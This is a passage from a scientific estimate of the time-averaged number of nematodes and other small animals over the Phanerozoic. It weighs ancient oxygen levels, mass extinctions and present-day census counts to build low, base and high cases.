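The most detailed method works out how fast oxygen was produced and used up. Respiration consumes more than 99 percent of the oxygen that photosynthesis releases. A surplus remains only when sediment buries organic matter before it decays, and each buried carbon atom leaves one molecule of oxygen behind. Limestone provides a record of this burial. Photosynthesis takes up light carbon atoms more readily than heavy ones, so organic matter is about 27 parts per thousand lighter than the carbon dissolved in seawater. When more organic matter is buried, the remaining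 carbon becomes heavier, and so does the limestone that forms from it:

organic share of buried carbon = (limestone value − value of incoming carbon) ÷ 27

Suppose volcanoes and weathering supply carbon with a value of −5 parts per thousand, and the limestone has a value of +1. The organic share is then 6 ÷ 27, or 22 percent. If the limestone value rises to +3, the share is 30 percent. A model multiplies the share by the total carbon buried, subtracts the oxygen that old rocks use up as they weather, and repeats this through the eon. It treats sulphur in a similar way, because the burial of pyrite, an iron sulphide, also leaves oxygen behind.

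Charcoal occurs in rocks from much of the last 430 million years, which suggests that oxygen was above about 15 percent when it formed, because fires in experiments cannot sustain themselves below that level. The amount of charcoal in coal also gives a rough curve of oxygen over time. Charcoal and similar material make up about 4 percent of recent samples and 44 percent of coal from the early Permian. The curve sets the Permian maximum at 30 percent oxygen, on the assumption that fires would destroy too much vegetation above that level.

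Trace metals such as cerium, selenium and cobalt in marine rocks reflect the oxygen in the water where the rocks formed. They are a much less reliable guide to oxygen in the air, because the ocean holds less than 1 percent of the oxygen in the air and sea combined, and the concentration in seawater varies greatly from place to place. The cerium method gives as little as 0.2 percent oxygen in the air at the start of the Devonian, which is inconsistent with the charcoal evidence.

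### Where the curves disagree

The table compares the charcoal curve with two curves based on isotopes. The values are percentages of the air.

| Curve | Cambrian | Devonian | Carboniferous–Permian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopes, 2018 | Above 35 | No late drop that could explain the lack of insect fossils | No marked peak |
| Isotopes, 2023 | 5 to 10 | 15 to 20 | Above 25 |
| Charcoal | No record | Rising | About 30 |

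The 2018 curve comes from *Phanerozoic pO2 and the early evolution of terrestrial animals* (Schachat, Labandeira and colleagues, 2018), which put a newer carbon record into an established model. Its high Cambrian value probably results from the way the model handled sulphur. The difference between light and heavy sulphur in buried pyrite is normally about 35 parts per thousand, but the model made it shrink as oxygen fell, to only about 4 at 2.5 percent oxygen. Since the formula divides by this difference, matching the rocks required the model to include an enormous amount of pyrite burial, which produced a lot of oxygen. Krause and colleagues replaced that part of the model later in 2018, and the Cambrian values fell considerably.

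Mills and colleagues updated the revised model and ran it 5,000 times with different inputs. Their low Cambrian estimate also agrees with chemical evidence that much of the deeper water had no oxygen. In a simple model of the ocean, this happens when the air has less than about 12 percent oxygen. But newer three-dimensional models show that, with the continents in their early Palaeozoic positions, large parts of the deep sea could have lacked oxygen even if the air had as much as it does today. There is therefore better evidence that the deep sea was low in oxygen than there is for any particular percentage in the air.

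The review *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* places the change to near-modern oxygen levels and a widely ventilated deep ocean in the Devonian, about 419 to 359 million years ago. If so, low oxygen could have reduced marine populations for roughly the first 120 to 180 million years of the Phanerozoic, or 22 to 33 percent of it.

### Presence, size and number

Oxygen can limit where animals live and how large they grow. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that large predatory fish need an atmosphere with at least 7 to 12 percent oxygen, while the animals of the Cambrian sea floor may have needed only about 2 percent. *Episodic body size variations of early Paleozoic trilobites associated with marine redox* links changes in the size of trilobites, extinct sea-floor arthropods, to changes in the water's oxygen.

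Where there is enough oxygen for animals to live, their numbers depend mainly on food, so we can't work out the number of animals from either effect. Smaller animals need less food, and a drop in oxygen that removes large animals can even leave more for them.

### How thick a worm can be

Nematodes have no gills, blood vessels or heart. Oxygen diffuses in through their skin, and a simple calculation shows how thick a worm can be before no oxygen reaches its centre.

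Treat the worm as a long cylinder of radius R, whose tissue uses M millilitres of oxygen per cubic centimetre per hour. For each centimetre of length, the tissue within a distance r of the centre uses πr²M. All of that oxygen has to cross a surface of area 2πr, so the concentration must rise outwards at a rate of Mr ÷ 2D, where D measures how fast oxygen diffuses. Adding this up from the centre to the skin gives a total difference of MR² ÷ 4D. The difference cannot exceed C, the concentration in the water outside, so the greatest possible radius is

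R = √(4DC ÷ M).

A reasonable value of D for tissue is 10^-5 cm² per second, or 0.036 cm² per hour. For M, the respiration that van den Hoogen and colleagues calculated for soil nematodes comes to about 1 millilitre per cubic centimetre of worm per hour. Seawater at 10 °C in contact with today's air holds about 6.3 millilitres of oxygen per litre, or 0.0063 per cubic centimetre, which gives

R = √(4 × 0.036 × 0.0063 ÷ 1) ≈ 0.03 cm, or 300 micrometres.

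| Water | Oxygen (ml per litre) | Greatest radius (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface water under today's air | 6.3 | 300 |
| Surface water under air with 5 percent oxygen | 1.5 | 150 |
| Upper limit of an oxygen-minimum zone | 0.5 | 85 |
| Sea floor at 305 m off Peru | 0.013 | 14 |

Many marine nematodes have a radius of only 10 to 20 micrometres, so even the lowest estimate of Cambrian oxygen would leave them plenty in shallow water. Off Peru, worms of this size are close to the limit. The true limit could be lower than the table suggests, because the calculation ignores the still water around the worm and the loss of oxygen within the mud. It could be higher, because worms in cold water use oxygen more slowly.

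An animal with a radius of 1 mm and the same metabolism would need 69 millilitres of oxygen per litre of water, eleven times what surface water holds. Larger animals manage with gills, circulating blood and slower metabolism, but they usually need more oxygen in the water than a nematode does.

### Oxygen-minimum zones today

Oxygen-minimum zones are layers of the ocean where decay uses up oxygen faster than currents replace it. They form under very productive water, at depths of roughly 100 to 1,000 m, and touch the sea floor along some coasts and underwater mountains. For *Meiofaunal distributions on the Peru margin*, Neira, Sellanes and colleagues (2001) took cores at four depths through and below one of these zones and compared their counts with earlier counts from Oman and from Volcano 7, an underwater mountain off Mexico.

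| Site | Depth | Oxygen (ml per litre) | Nematodes per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 305 m | 0.013 | 1,510,000 |
| Peru | 562 m | 0.027 or 0.227 | 410,000 |
| Peru | 830 m | 0.745 | 380,000 |
| Peru | 1,210 m | 1.624 | 440,000 |
| Oman | 700 m | 0.16 | 2,500,000 |
| Volcano 7 | 745 m | 0.09 | 190,000 |

(The paper gives two different oxygen values for the site at 562 m.)

Off Peru, the site with the least oxygen had more than three times as many nematodes as any deeper site, and about three times as many small animals as the depth line of Wei and colleagues predicts for 305 m. On Volcano 7, densities were two to eight times lower on the flank and at the base, where there was more oxygen, than at the summit.

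Food is the most likely reason. The top centimetre of mud at the shallowest Peruvian site had four to nine times as much pigment from dead algae as the other sites. Across the Peruvian samples, nematode numbers rose with pigment (a correlation of 0.80) but showed no significant relation to oxygen. The study had only four oxygen readings, however, so it was unlikely to detect one. Low oxygen probably adds to the food supply, because animals in the water above eat less of the sinking material.

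Other small animals fared much worse. Copepods and their larvae were absent from the shallowest site and increased steadily to 66,000 per square metre at the deepest. Neira and colleagues suggest that nematodes also benefit because their predators and competitors disappear. Volcano 7 did have fewer kinds of fish and large invertebrates that might eat them. But off Peru, the site with the most nematodes also had the highest number of larger animals, including about 13,000 small relatives of earthworms per square metre, so a lack of larger animals cannot be the whole explanation there.

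The team took these samples during the strong El Niño of 1997–98. According to *Benthic processes on the Peru margin* (2002), the El Niño may have briefly brought a little more oxygen to the upper slope and reduced the supply of food, so the count may not be typical of other years. The count also comes from only four cores.

These sites show that nematodes can be abundant with about 0.2 percent as much oxygen as surface water has. Low oxygen would not necessarily increase numbers across a whole ocean, since most of the deep sea has far less food than the coast of Peru.

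### When there is no oxygen at all

Animal numbers seem to change little as oxygen falls, and then drop sharply when it runs out. Some nematodes can survive for a time without oxygen, but almost no animals are known to live their whole lives without it. The deep Black Sea has no oxygen and contains poisonous hydrogen sulphide, and few if any animals live on its floor. Reports of live ones are disputed, partly because dead animals sink from above and can look well preserved. For a global estimate, it is reasonable to count permanently oxygen-free sea floor as empty.

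### Giant insects

About 300 million years ago, some relatives of dragonflies had wingspans of more than 70 cm. Many biologists have attributed their size to the high oxygen levels of the time. Insects carry air to their tissues through branching tubes called tracheae. Much of the oxygen moves by diffusion, so it should reach deeper into a large body when the air contains more of it.

Schachat argued against this because the 2018 curve had no marked oxygen peak when the giants lived. That argument is now weaker, since the 2023 curve has the peak again. (One researcher, Bradley Cramer, worked on both.)

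In 2026 Snelling and colleagues measured tracheoles, the finest air tubes, in the flight muscles of 44 insect species. The share of muscle taken up by tracheoles rose only 1.8-fold over a 10,000-fold range of body size, according to BBC Science Focus' *The (terrifying) reason these giant insects may not be gone forever*. Wits Faculty of Health Sciences' *The Breathing Myth That Misled Insect Biology* reports that even the largest insects that ever lived would have needed only about 1 percent of their flight muscle for these tubes. In birds and mammals, capillaries often take up as much as 10 percent of the flight or heart muscle.

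This is good evidence that insects had room for more tubes, but the larger tubes that supply them could still have limited the flow of oxygen. Oxygen-rich air could also have helped in other ways. Cannell (2024), in *The possible adaption of the human respiratory system to past atmospheres*, argues that the giants needed denser, oxygen-rich air to fly without overheating. The University of Greifswald's *Atmospheric oxygen not decisive for the body size of insects* suggests that predators or the mechanics of the outer skeleton set the maximum size.

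The dispute hardly affects a population estimate. Most Carboniferous insects were moderate in size, according to *Insect Decline in the Anthropocene*, and large bodies are more likely to fossilise. By Damuth's relation, a flying predator of 100 g would be about a thirtieth as common as one of 1 g. Mites and springtails are far too small for these limits to affect them.

The shortage of insect fossils from the Devonian is more relevant to estimating how many insects there were. Schachat and colleagues found that the shortage needs no special explanation, such as low oxygen, if insects were neither diverse nor abundant before they evolved wings.

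Low oxygen has probably never reduced the number of small land animals much since the first forests appeared. Air with 15 percent oxygen contains 150 millilitres of oxygen per litre, more than twenty times as much as surface seawater does today. Charcoal is scarce or absent in parts of the Devonian, the early Triassic and the earliest Cretaceous, so oxygen may have fallen below 15 percent then, but a mite could live with much less. Waterlogged soil is an exception because it can lose its oxygen under any atmosphere.

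### How much lower marine counts could have been

Geologists cannot map the oxygen-free sea floor of the early Palaeozoic directly, because almost none of it survives. The present count by depth can still be used to estimate how much the total would fall if different areas lacked oxygen. The table is based on the lower estimate of 7.4 × 10^19 sea-floor meiofauna, with none in oxygen-free areas and present densities elsewhere.

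| Sea floor without oxygen | Share of all sea floor | Animals left | Share of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 100 percent |
| Half of the floor below 3,000 m | 38 percent | 5.4 × 10^19 | 73 percent |
| All of the floor below 3,000 m | 75 percent | 3.4 × 10^19 | 46 percent |
| All of the floor below 200 m | 94 percent | 1.1 × 10^19 | 15 percent |

The last row is close to a worst case, because waves and winds mix oxygen into shallow water, and the continental shelves stay fairly well oxygenated in the three-dimensional models. It is also based on shelves no larger than today's. If higher seas had flooded another 4 × 10^13 square metres of land, as in the earlier example, the added shallow floor would have held another 2 × 10^19 animals, raising the total to 43 percent of today's.

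Long periods of low oxygen could therefore have reduced the number of sea-floor animals by as much as about sevenfold, or not at all, but they probably reduced it by no more than about half. The effect would have been greatest in the Cambrian and largely over by the end of the Devonian. Halving the population would lower the bottom of the Cambrian range from 5 × 10^18 to about 2.5 × 10^18 animals. The top of the range would stay at 9 × 10^20, because oxygen may have reached most of the sea floor even in the Cambrian.

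## Allowing for mass extinctions

Low oxygen may have kept sea-floor animals scarcer than today for more than 100 million years. Mass extinctions were more severe but much shorter. *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery* (Nicholls, Wignall and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the worst, at the end of the Permian, wiped out 81 to 94 percent of marine animal species. A mass extinction's effect on the average population depends on how many fewer animals were alive and for how long, and the number of species lost is a poor guide to either.

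### Refilling a habitat

Suppose a bay has 100 species of worm with a million members each, and 90 of the species die out, leaving a tenth of the worms. If the mud still provides as much food as before, the ten surviving species can multiply until they eat all of it, which takes 3.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, which is slow for most small worms, the worms return to their original number in little more than three years. Even if only one worm in a million had survived, 20 doublings would be enough. But the bay still has only ten species, and it may take millions of years for others to evolve.

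Nicholls and colleagues report that marine diversity took at least 5 million years to recover from the end-Permian extinction, and complex food webs on the continental shelf took 8 to 10 million. Long before then, a few hardy species, such as the bivalve *Claraia*, had formed communities with many individuals but few species. The extinction had eliminated few broad ways of life, so most habitats still had some species that could use them. The number of animals could therefore stay low for millions of years only if food, oxygen or temperature remained unfavourable.

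### What five extinctions do to the average

Suppose numbers fell by 90 percent for 5 million years in each of the five largest extinctions and were otherwise constant. The average over 540 million years would fall by

5 × 0.9 × 5 ÷ 540 ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 percent, which is 0.02 orders of magnitude. The table gives the fall in the average for other depths and durations, again with five equal extinctions.

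| Animals lost | For 0.3 million years | For 1 million years | For 5 million years | For 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent | 2.3 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.8 percent | 4.2 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 9.2 percent |

Once most of the animals are gone, how long a crisis lasts matters much more than how far numbers fall. The table is also based on the assumption that numbers stay at their lowest level until the end of each crisis. If they recovered steadily instead, the effect would be half as large.

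To halve the average, a 90 percent loss would have to last 60 million years in each of the five extinctions, and a complete loss would have to last 54 million years. Either would leave the Earth almost empty of animals for about half of the Phanerozoic. Both durations are also longer than the 51 million years between the end-Permian and end-Triassic extinctions.

Two complications make little difference to the average. Soil nematodes may have been scarce before the first forests, 385 million years ago, so their average depends mainly on the time since then. Four of the five extinctions fall in that period, and they would lower the average by 4.7 percent. There were also many smaller extinctions, and if 20 of them each halved the number of animals for 2 million years, they would lower the average by another 3.7 percent.

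### Shells after the end-Permian extinction

In their 2025 compilation of limestone samples, Singh and colleagues found that shell content largely followed diversity across the three major extinctions for which they had detailed data. It fell the most in the end-Permian extinction, to about 3 percent of the rock.

A site in South China shows how the fall and recovery varied from place to place. In *The Pattern and Timing of Biotic Recovery from the End-Permian Extinction*, Payne, Lehrmann and colleagues (2006) studied the Great Bank of Guizhou, an isolated limestone platform in the open sea. They measured the composition of 349 samples from its shallow interior, edge and deeper slope. The table gives shell as a percentage of the rock. The values for ostracods, small crustaceans with two-part shells, are calculated from their share of the identifiable animal remains.

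| Interval | Interior, all shell | Deeper slope, all shell | Interior, ostracods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last part of the Permian | 30.5 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| Early Triassic, first part | 1.1 | Almost none | 0.01 |
| Early Triassic, second part | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Early Triassic, third part | 0.7 | 0.3 or 1.2 | 0.09 |
| Early Triassic, last part | Not measured | 5.1 | Not measured |
| Middle Triassic | 0.7 | 8 to 10 | 0.03 |

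(For the slope in the third part of the Early Triassic, the paper's text and table give different values.)

In the interior, shell fell by 96 percent, a little more than the 90 percent in the calculation. On the slope, shell returned to its Permian level within about five million years. Much of the later material was *Tubiphytes*, a fossil that may be mostly cement deposited around an alga. But identifiable animal remains also recovered, from almost nothing to 3.9 percent of the rock by the end of the Early Triassic, compared with 4.6 percent before the extinction.

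Middle Triassic samples from the interior still contain very little shell, but they come from lagoons and tidal flats behind a newly formed reef, where local conditions may have kept shells scarce. If the 96 percent loss had lasted 15 million years everywhere, the end-Permian extinction alone would lower the Phanerozoic average by 2.7 percent.

These low percentages and the reports of crowded Early Triassic sea floors can both be right, because a thin bed packed with one species of bivalve adds little to the average of a thick stack of almost shell-free limestone. The crowded beds show that survivors could be numerous in some places at some times, but they probably weren't in most.

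### The end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions

Singh, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Reduction in animal abundance and oxygen availability*, examined 293 slices of limestone from four sites in Italy where the rocks span the end-Triassic extinction. Shell content fell abruptly at all four sites and began to recover within about two million years. The rock's chemistry suggests that local seawater had the least oxygen soon after the extinction, when shells were scarce. The team concludes that mass extinction "generally leads to mass rarity among survivors".

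This may not be true of animals everywhere. *Assessing abundance changes in skeletal marine organisms across the end-Triassic mass extinction* (Singh, Bachan and colleagues, 2019) reports that shell at a site in the southern Apennines fell from 11 percent of the rock to 4 percent and later rose to 13 percent. But animals contributed about 1 percent both before and after the extinction. Algae fell from 10 to 5 percent, and foraminifera from 2 percent to almost nothing. (The parts add up to slightly more than the totals.) The fall in shell content at this site therefore greatly exaggerates the loss of organisms with a nervous system.

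After the end-Cretaceous extinction, animals returned to the sea floor quickly. Lowery, Bralower and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid recovery of life at ground zero of the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, studied a core from the asteroid's crater in Mexico. The impact stirred up fine mud, which settled in a layer 76 cm thick. Even the finest grains would have reached the bottom in about six years, and the top 20 cm contains burrows. The burrows are flattened and full of the same brown mud, so animals must have dug them while the layer was still soft. Dating based on helium from space dust is less precise and shows only that the layer formed in under 8,000 years.

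By 30,000 years after the impact, the crater floor had more than 60 species of foraminifera and enough food for a varied community of burrowers. In some other parts of the Gulf of Mexico and the North Atlantic, the supply of food sinking from the surface took 300,000 years to recover, longer than in most regions. *Bottom-Water Conditions in a Marine Basin after the Cretaceous–Paleogene Impact Event* reports that seafloor foraminifera had no major extinction, although their food supply took a few hundred thousand years to recover fully.

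These results allow a separate estimate for each extinction. The shell record shows a marked drop in the Late Devonian, which Stanford University dates to about 375 to 360 million years ago, but gives no figure for the size of the drop. The table uses an assumed loss of half for that whole period, the original assumption for the end-Ordovician extinction, and a long recovery for the end-Triassic.

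| Extinction | Animals lost | Duration (million years) | Fall in the Phanerozoic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 90 percent | 5 | 0.8 percent |
| Late Devonian | 50 percent | 15 | 1.4 percent |
| End-Permian | 90 percent | 5 | 0.8 percent |
| End-Triassic | 64 percent | 5 | 0.6 percent |
| End-Cretaceous | 90 percent | 0.3 | 0.05 percent |
| Total | | | 3.7 percent |

The total is close to the original 4 percent, though two of the five extinctions rest mostly on assumptions.

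### Burrows and meiofauna

Shells leave out soft-bodied animals, but burrows record some of them. Cribb and Bottjer (2020), in *Complex marine bioturbation ecosystem engineering behaviors persisted*, compiled 164 kinds of burrow and trail from shallow seas of the Permian and early Triassic. Every way of burrowing that existed before the end-Permian extinction continued after it, but burrows became shallower. Kinds deeper than 6 cm made up less than a fifth of the total in the Early Triassic and half in the first stage of the Middle Triassic. The study counted each kind only once per depth level in each interval, so it cannot show how many burrowers there were.

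Shallow burrows suggest that oxygen did not reach far into the mud. Most meiofauna live in the top few centimetres, so they could have lost some of their habitat without disappearing. There is no series of nematode fossils to show whether this happened.

Ostracods and small foraminifera are the nearest substitutes, and they were also hit by the extinction. At Liangfengya in South China, according to *Different triggers for the two pulses of mass extinction*, some of the small species survived the first wave, but most died out in the second. On the Great Bank of Guizhou, ostracod remains fell by more than 90 percent, then almost regained their Permian share of the rock while total shell was still down by 95 percent. This recovery is uncertain because a share of 0.15 percent amounts to only about one counted point for every two slices, and the share later fell again. Still, it is some evidence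 that small animals recovered sooner than large ones.

The largest danger to nematodes was probably a complete loss of oxygen. They tolerate very low oxygen, but *The first metazoa living in permanently anoxic conditions* supports assuming that oxygen-free sea floor had no living nematodes. In mud from an oxygen-free Mediterranean basin, a dye strongly coloured tiny armoured animals called loriciferans, which suggests they were alive. The nematodes took up little dye and had probably been dead for some time.

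*Dynamic anoxic ferruginous conditions during the end-Permian mass extinction and recovery* (Clarkson, Wood and colleagues, 2016) describes a recovery of about 5 million years and investigates how oxygen-free water spread and shrank during it. If all sea floor deeper than 200 m had lacked oxygen for all that time, the number of sea-floor meiofauna would have been about 15 percent of today's. Even that loss would lower their average number over the Phanerozoic by only 0.8 percent.

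Heat would also have reduced numbers. Bagherpour, Ardakani and colleagues (2026), in *Habitability at the edge of the redox boundary*, cite evidence from Iran that tropical water warmed from 25 to 35 °C in at most 37,000 years. By the formula that Potapov's team used for springtails, an animal burns about 2.3 times as much energy at 35 °C as at 25 °C, so the same food would support fewer than half as many animals. But the worst conditions did not last the whole 5 million years. Nicholls and colleagues describe a cooler interval with more oxygen, then another peak of heat, then a long improvement.

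### Soil animals and insects

On land, the best evidence of rapid recovery also comes from burrows. Chin, Pearson and Ekdale (2013), in *Fossil Worm Burrows Reveal Very Early Terrestrial Animal Activity*, found closely packed burrows in North Dakota only about 6 cm above the clay that fell after the end-Cretaceous impact. Based on how fast peat and mud build up, they estimate that worms, probably earthworms, made the burrows 650 to 4,300 years after the impact. Earthworms eat decaying matter, which remains available when living plants die. Many nematodes, mites and springtails belong to the same food web, so they may have survived for the same reason, at least until the dead matter ran out.

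The end-Permian extinction was worse for land animals too. *Ecological dynamics of terrestrial and freshwater ecosystems across three mid-Phanerozoic mass extinctions* modeled food webs in northwest China and found that recovery was slow after the end-Permian extinction, but not after the end-Triassic or an earlier Permian one. River and lake beds in North China contain no burrows from roughly the first two to three million years after the end-Permian extinction, according to *Rapid riparian ecosystem recovery in low-latitudinal North China*. The forests there had also disappeared, which would have greatly reduced the food in the soil.

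The end-Permian extinction is the only one that removed many major insect groups. Insect fossils mainly show which kinds existed, however, and feeding damage on fossil leaves is more useful for judging abundance. In North Dakota, specialised damage such as leaf mines nearly vanished at the end of the Cretaceous, while general chewing later became as common as before. This suggests that the amount of feeding recovered before the variety of insects did. Leaf damage is of little use for estimating the numbers of mites and springtails, which are far more numerous.

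### Smaller survivors

Animals are often smaller after a mass extinction, which palaeontologists call the Lilliput effect. This may happen because large species die out, surviving species become smaller, or fewer animals live long enough to reach full size. Payne and colleagues found Middle Triassic snails up to 15 cm tall, while all known Early Triassic snails are much smaller. In North China, burrows averaged 4.06 mm wide before the end-Permian extinction and 2.06 mm wide when they reappeared, and every type of burrow had become narrower.

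If the animals kept the same shape, halving their width made them about 7.7 times lighter. The same biomass would then contain 7.7 times as many animals. Small animals burn more energy per gram, so the same food would support a smaller increase:

7.7^0.75 ≈ 4.6 times as many animals.

If the food supply fell by 90 percent, numbers would fall by 54 percent instead of 90. The fall in shell content may therefore exaggerate the loss of individuals. Nematodes, mites and springtails were already tiny and probably couldn't shrink much, but they could have eaten some of the food that larger animals left.

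### A lasting change in which animals dominate

An extinction could affect the average much more if numbers never returned to their earlier level. If the end-Permian extinction had permanently halved the number of animals, the Phanerozoic average would be 23 percent lower than without it, and if it had permanently doubled the number, the average would be 47 percent higher. *Rarity in mass extinctions and the future of ecosystems* (2015) argues that when abundant groups become rare, this may affect the rest of life more than extinction itself does, which is a general reason to take the possibility of a permanent change seriously.

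The dominant sea-floor animals certainly changed. In South China, sponges, sea lilies and brachiopods gave way to snails and bivalves. *A multiscale view of the Phanerozoic fossil record* (Rojas, Calatayud and colleagues, 2021) reports an abrupt worldwide shift in sea-floor communities at the end of the Permian. It also reports a gradual one in the middle of the Cretaceous, so the dominant animals can change without a mass extinction.

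The number of small animals depends mainly on food, so it need not have changed as much as the dominant shells did. Shell content eventually rose above its Permian level, which is evidence against a permanent fall in the food supply of shallow seas. The change in dominant shells could matter more for a count of neurons, because sponges have none and snails have thousands. But separate population estimates for each period would already reflect any lasting change, so correcting for the extinction as well would count it twice.

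## Calculating the average population over time

A time-averaged population is the integral of the standing population over an interval, divided by the length of the interval:

N̄ = (1 ÷ T) × ∫ N(t) dt

Nobody knows N(t), the standing population at time t, in detail, so in practice the calculation splits the interval into k periods and uses one population for each:

N̄ = (N₁t₁ + N₂t₂ + … + Nₖtₖ) ÷ T

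N₁ is the population in the earliest period, t₁ is the length of that period, and so on. Each population counts in proportion to how long it lasted. If a pond has 100 worms for nine years and 1,000 in the tenth, the average is (100 × 9 + 1,000 × 1) ÷ 10 = 190.

### Present-day counts in one table

The table brings together the ranges for animals alive today.

| Group | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
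| Soil nematodes | 2 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Sea-floor meiofauna, mostly nematodes | 7 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Copepods | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 |
| Land arthropods | 5 × 10^18 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Vertebrates | 10^14 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Total | 2.9 × 10^20 | 7.5 × 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^21 |

If all the sea-floor animals count as nematodes, nematodes make up 95 percent of the low total, 85 percent of the central one and 69 percent of the high one. They also account for two-thirds of the gap between the low and high totals. Copepods account for nearly all the rest of the gap, because their high estimate is about 100 times their low one. Removing land arthropods and vertebrates from the table would not change any total by more than 2 percent.

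The total leaves out several groups, but including them would probably change it little. Reducing Suffering guesses that rotifers, microscopic animals that live in water and damp soil, are about as numerous as land arthropods. Lakes cover about 5 × 10^12 square metres, so even a million nematodes per square metre of lake bed would add only 5 × 10^18 nematodes.

NOAA's *What are “marine meiofauna”?*, written by two researchers at Florida State University, gives a much higher "rough estimate" of 10^21 marine nematodes but no calculation. Spread over the whole sea floor, that is 2.8 million per square metre, about five times what the depth line of Wei and colleagues predicts for even the shallowest water. This is too high for the table, but worth testing in the average.

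### The base case

The base case covers Cotra's 600 million years and counts only nematodes. The sea floor has 2 × 10^20 throughout. Soil has 4.4 × 10^20, the total that van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated, but only for the last 400 million years, and none before that. The average is

(200 × 2 × 10^20 + 400 × 6.4 × 10^20) ÷ 600 ≈ 4.9 × 10^20,

or 77 percent of today's 6.4 × 10^20.

Only the soil figure comes from a published census. The marine figure is an assumed round number within the range for today, and both dates are also assumptions. Nematodes may have originated only about 530 million years ago, and if the seas were empty before that, the average would be 4.7 × 10^20. The soil date of 400 million years ago falls between the Rhynie chert, which contains a nematode, and the first forests.

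Assuming that earlier land was empty also has little effect on the average. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo) cites an estimate that mosses, lichens, algae and similar ground cover held about 5 Gt of carbon between 500 and 400 million years ago, roughly the same as today. If this ground cover supported about 3 × 10^19 nematodes, as estimated earlier, 200 million years at that level would raise the average by 2 percent.

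The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the base case | Average | Compared with the base case |
|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes at 2 × 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 0.68 |
| Soil nematodes at 2 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 3.1 |
| Sea floor at 7 × 10^19 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.74 |
| Sea floor at 3 × 10^20 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 1.2 |
| Sea floor at 10^21, as NOAA suggests | 1.3 × 10^21 | 2.6 |
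| Sea floor at a tenth of 2 × 10^20 until 400 million years ago | 4.3 × 10^20 | 0.88 |
| Far north always at tropical density | 4.1 × 10^20 | 0.84 |
| Soil nematodes from 470 million years ago | 5.4 × 10^20 | 1.1 |
| Soil nematodes from 300 million years ago | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.85 |

Changing the assumed population history moves the average by at most about 16 percent, and including the five largest extinctions would lower it by only about 4 percent. The average depends far more on the number of nematodes in soil today. A better count that included deeper soil and measured how many nematodes are lost during extraction would improve the average more than a better date for the first soils.

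The average also has to be multiplied by the length of the interval it was calculated over. Over 540 million years instead of 600 million, the base case gives a higher average, 5.3 × 10^20, because less of the interval comes before soil nematodes. But the average multiplied by the time falls by 4 percent because the interval is 60 million years shorter. Multiplying the average for 540 million years by 600 million years would overstate the total by about 7 percent.

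### A low case and a high case

| Input | Low | Base | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from early to later conditions (million years ago) | 385 | 400 | 400 |
| Soil nematodes before the change | 0 | 0 | 10^20 |
| Soil nematodes after it | 1.5 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Sea-floor animals before the change | 7 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^20 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Sea-floor animals after it | 7 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^20 |
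| Average over 600 million years | 1.4 × 10^20 | 4.9 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^21 |

The low case starts from the lowest counts for today. It reduces soil nematodes to 73 percent of 2 × 10^20, as if the far north had always had the density of tropical soil. The early sea has a fifth of its present food supply, which cuts 7 × 10^19 animals to 1.4 × 10^19, and low oxygen then halves that number. The average is

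(215 × 7 × 10^18 + 385 × 2.2 × 10^20) ÷ 600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20.

The early sea contributes less than 2 percent of the average, so the great uncertainty about Cambrian food and oxygen has little effect on the result.

The high case uses the top of today's range for soil nematodes, 2 × 10^21, which allows for extraction losses, deeper soil and leaf litter. It also assumes that shallow shelves have always had 5 million animals per square metre, as rich coastal mud can today. Over the present shelf area of 2.1 × 10^13 square metres, this gives about 10^20 animals. Replacing the shelves' 15 percent share of the high marine count with this figure raises the sea-floor total from 3 × 10^20 to 3.6 × 10^20.

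Before 400 million years ago, the high case also has the sea covering another 4 × 10^13 square metres of land, which adds 2 × 10^20 animals. The remaining bare ground has 10^20 nematodes, the most that seems plausible. The average is

(200 × 6.6 × 10^20 + 400 × 2.4 × 10^21) ÷ 600 ≈ 1.8 × 10^21.

The calculation includes no extra flooding in the later period because flooding would lower the total. With 2 × 10^21 nematodes, soil has about 15 million per square metre, three times as many as even the rich shelf mud.

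The high average is about 13 times the low one. The low case sets every main input to reduce the average, and the high case sets every main input to raise it, so the true average probably lies well inside this range. Most of the difference again comes from today's counts. Combining the central counts with the history from the low case gives an average of 3.4 × 10^20, or 53 percent of today's number.

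Cotra assumed that the number of tiny animals had stayed similar, and these figures agree with that assumption to within about a factor of two. But this support is weaker than it looks, because all three cases assume that soils since the first forests have held roughly as many nematodes as modern soils do. There is no fossil record of nematode numbers to test this.

### Absence and scarcity

Suppose a population was at a fraction d of today's level for a share a of the interval, and at today's level for the rest. The average as a share of today's number is then

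1 − a × (1 − d).

For the average to be a tenth of today's number, a × (1 − d) has to equal 0.9. If the animals were absent, so that d is zero, their absence would have to last nine-tenths of the interval, or 540 of the 600 million years. In the base case, soil nematodes were absent for only a third of the interval, which lowers their own average by a third, or 0.18 orders of magnitude.

A low density throughout can lower the average tenfold even if the animals were always present. If d is 0.1 and a is 1, the average is a tenth of today's number. A period of scarcity cannot lower the average tenfold, however long it lasts, if the density stays above a tenth of today's.

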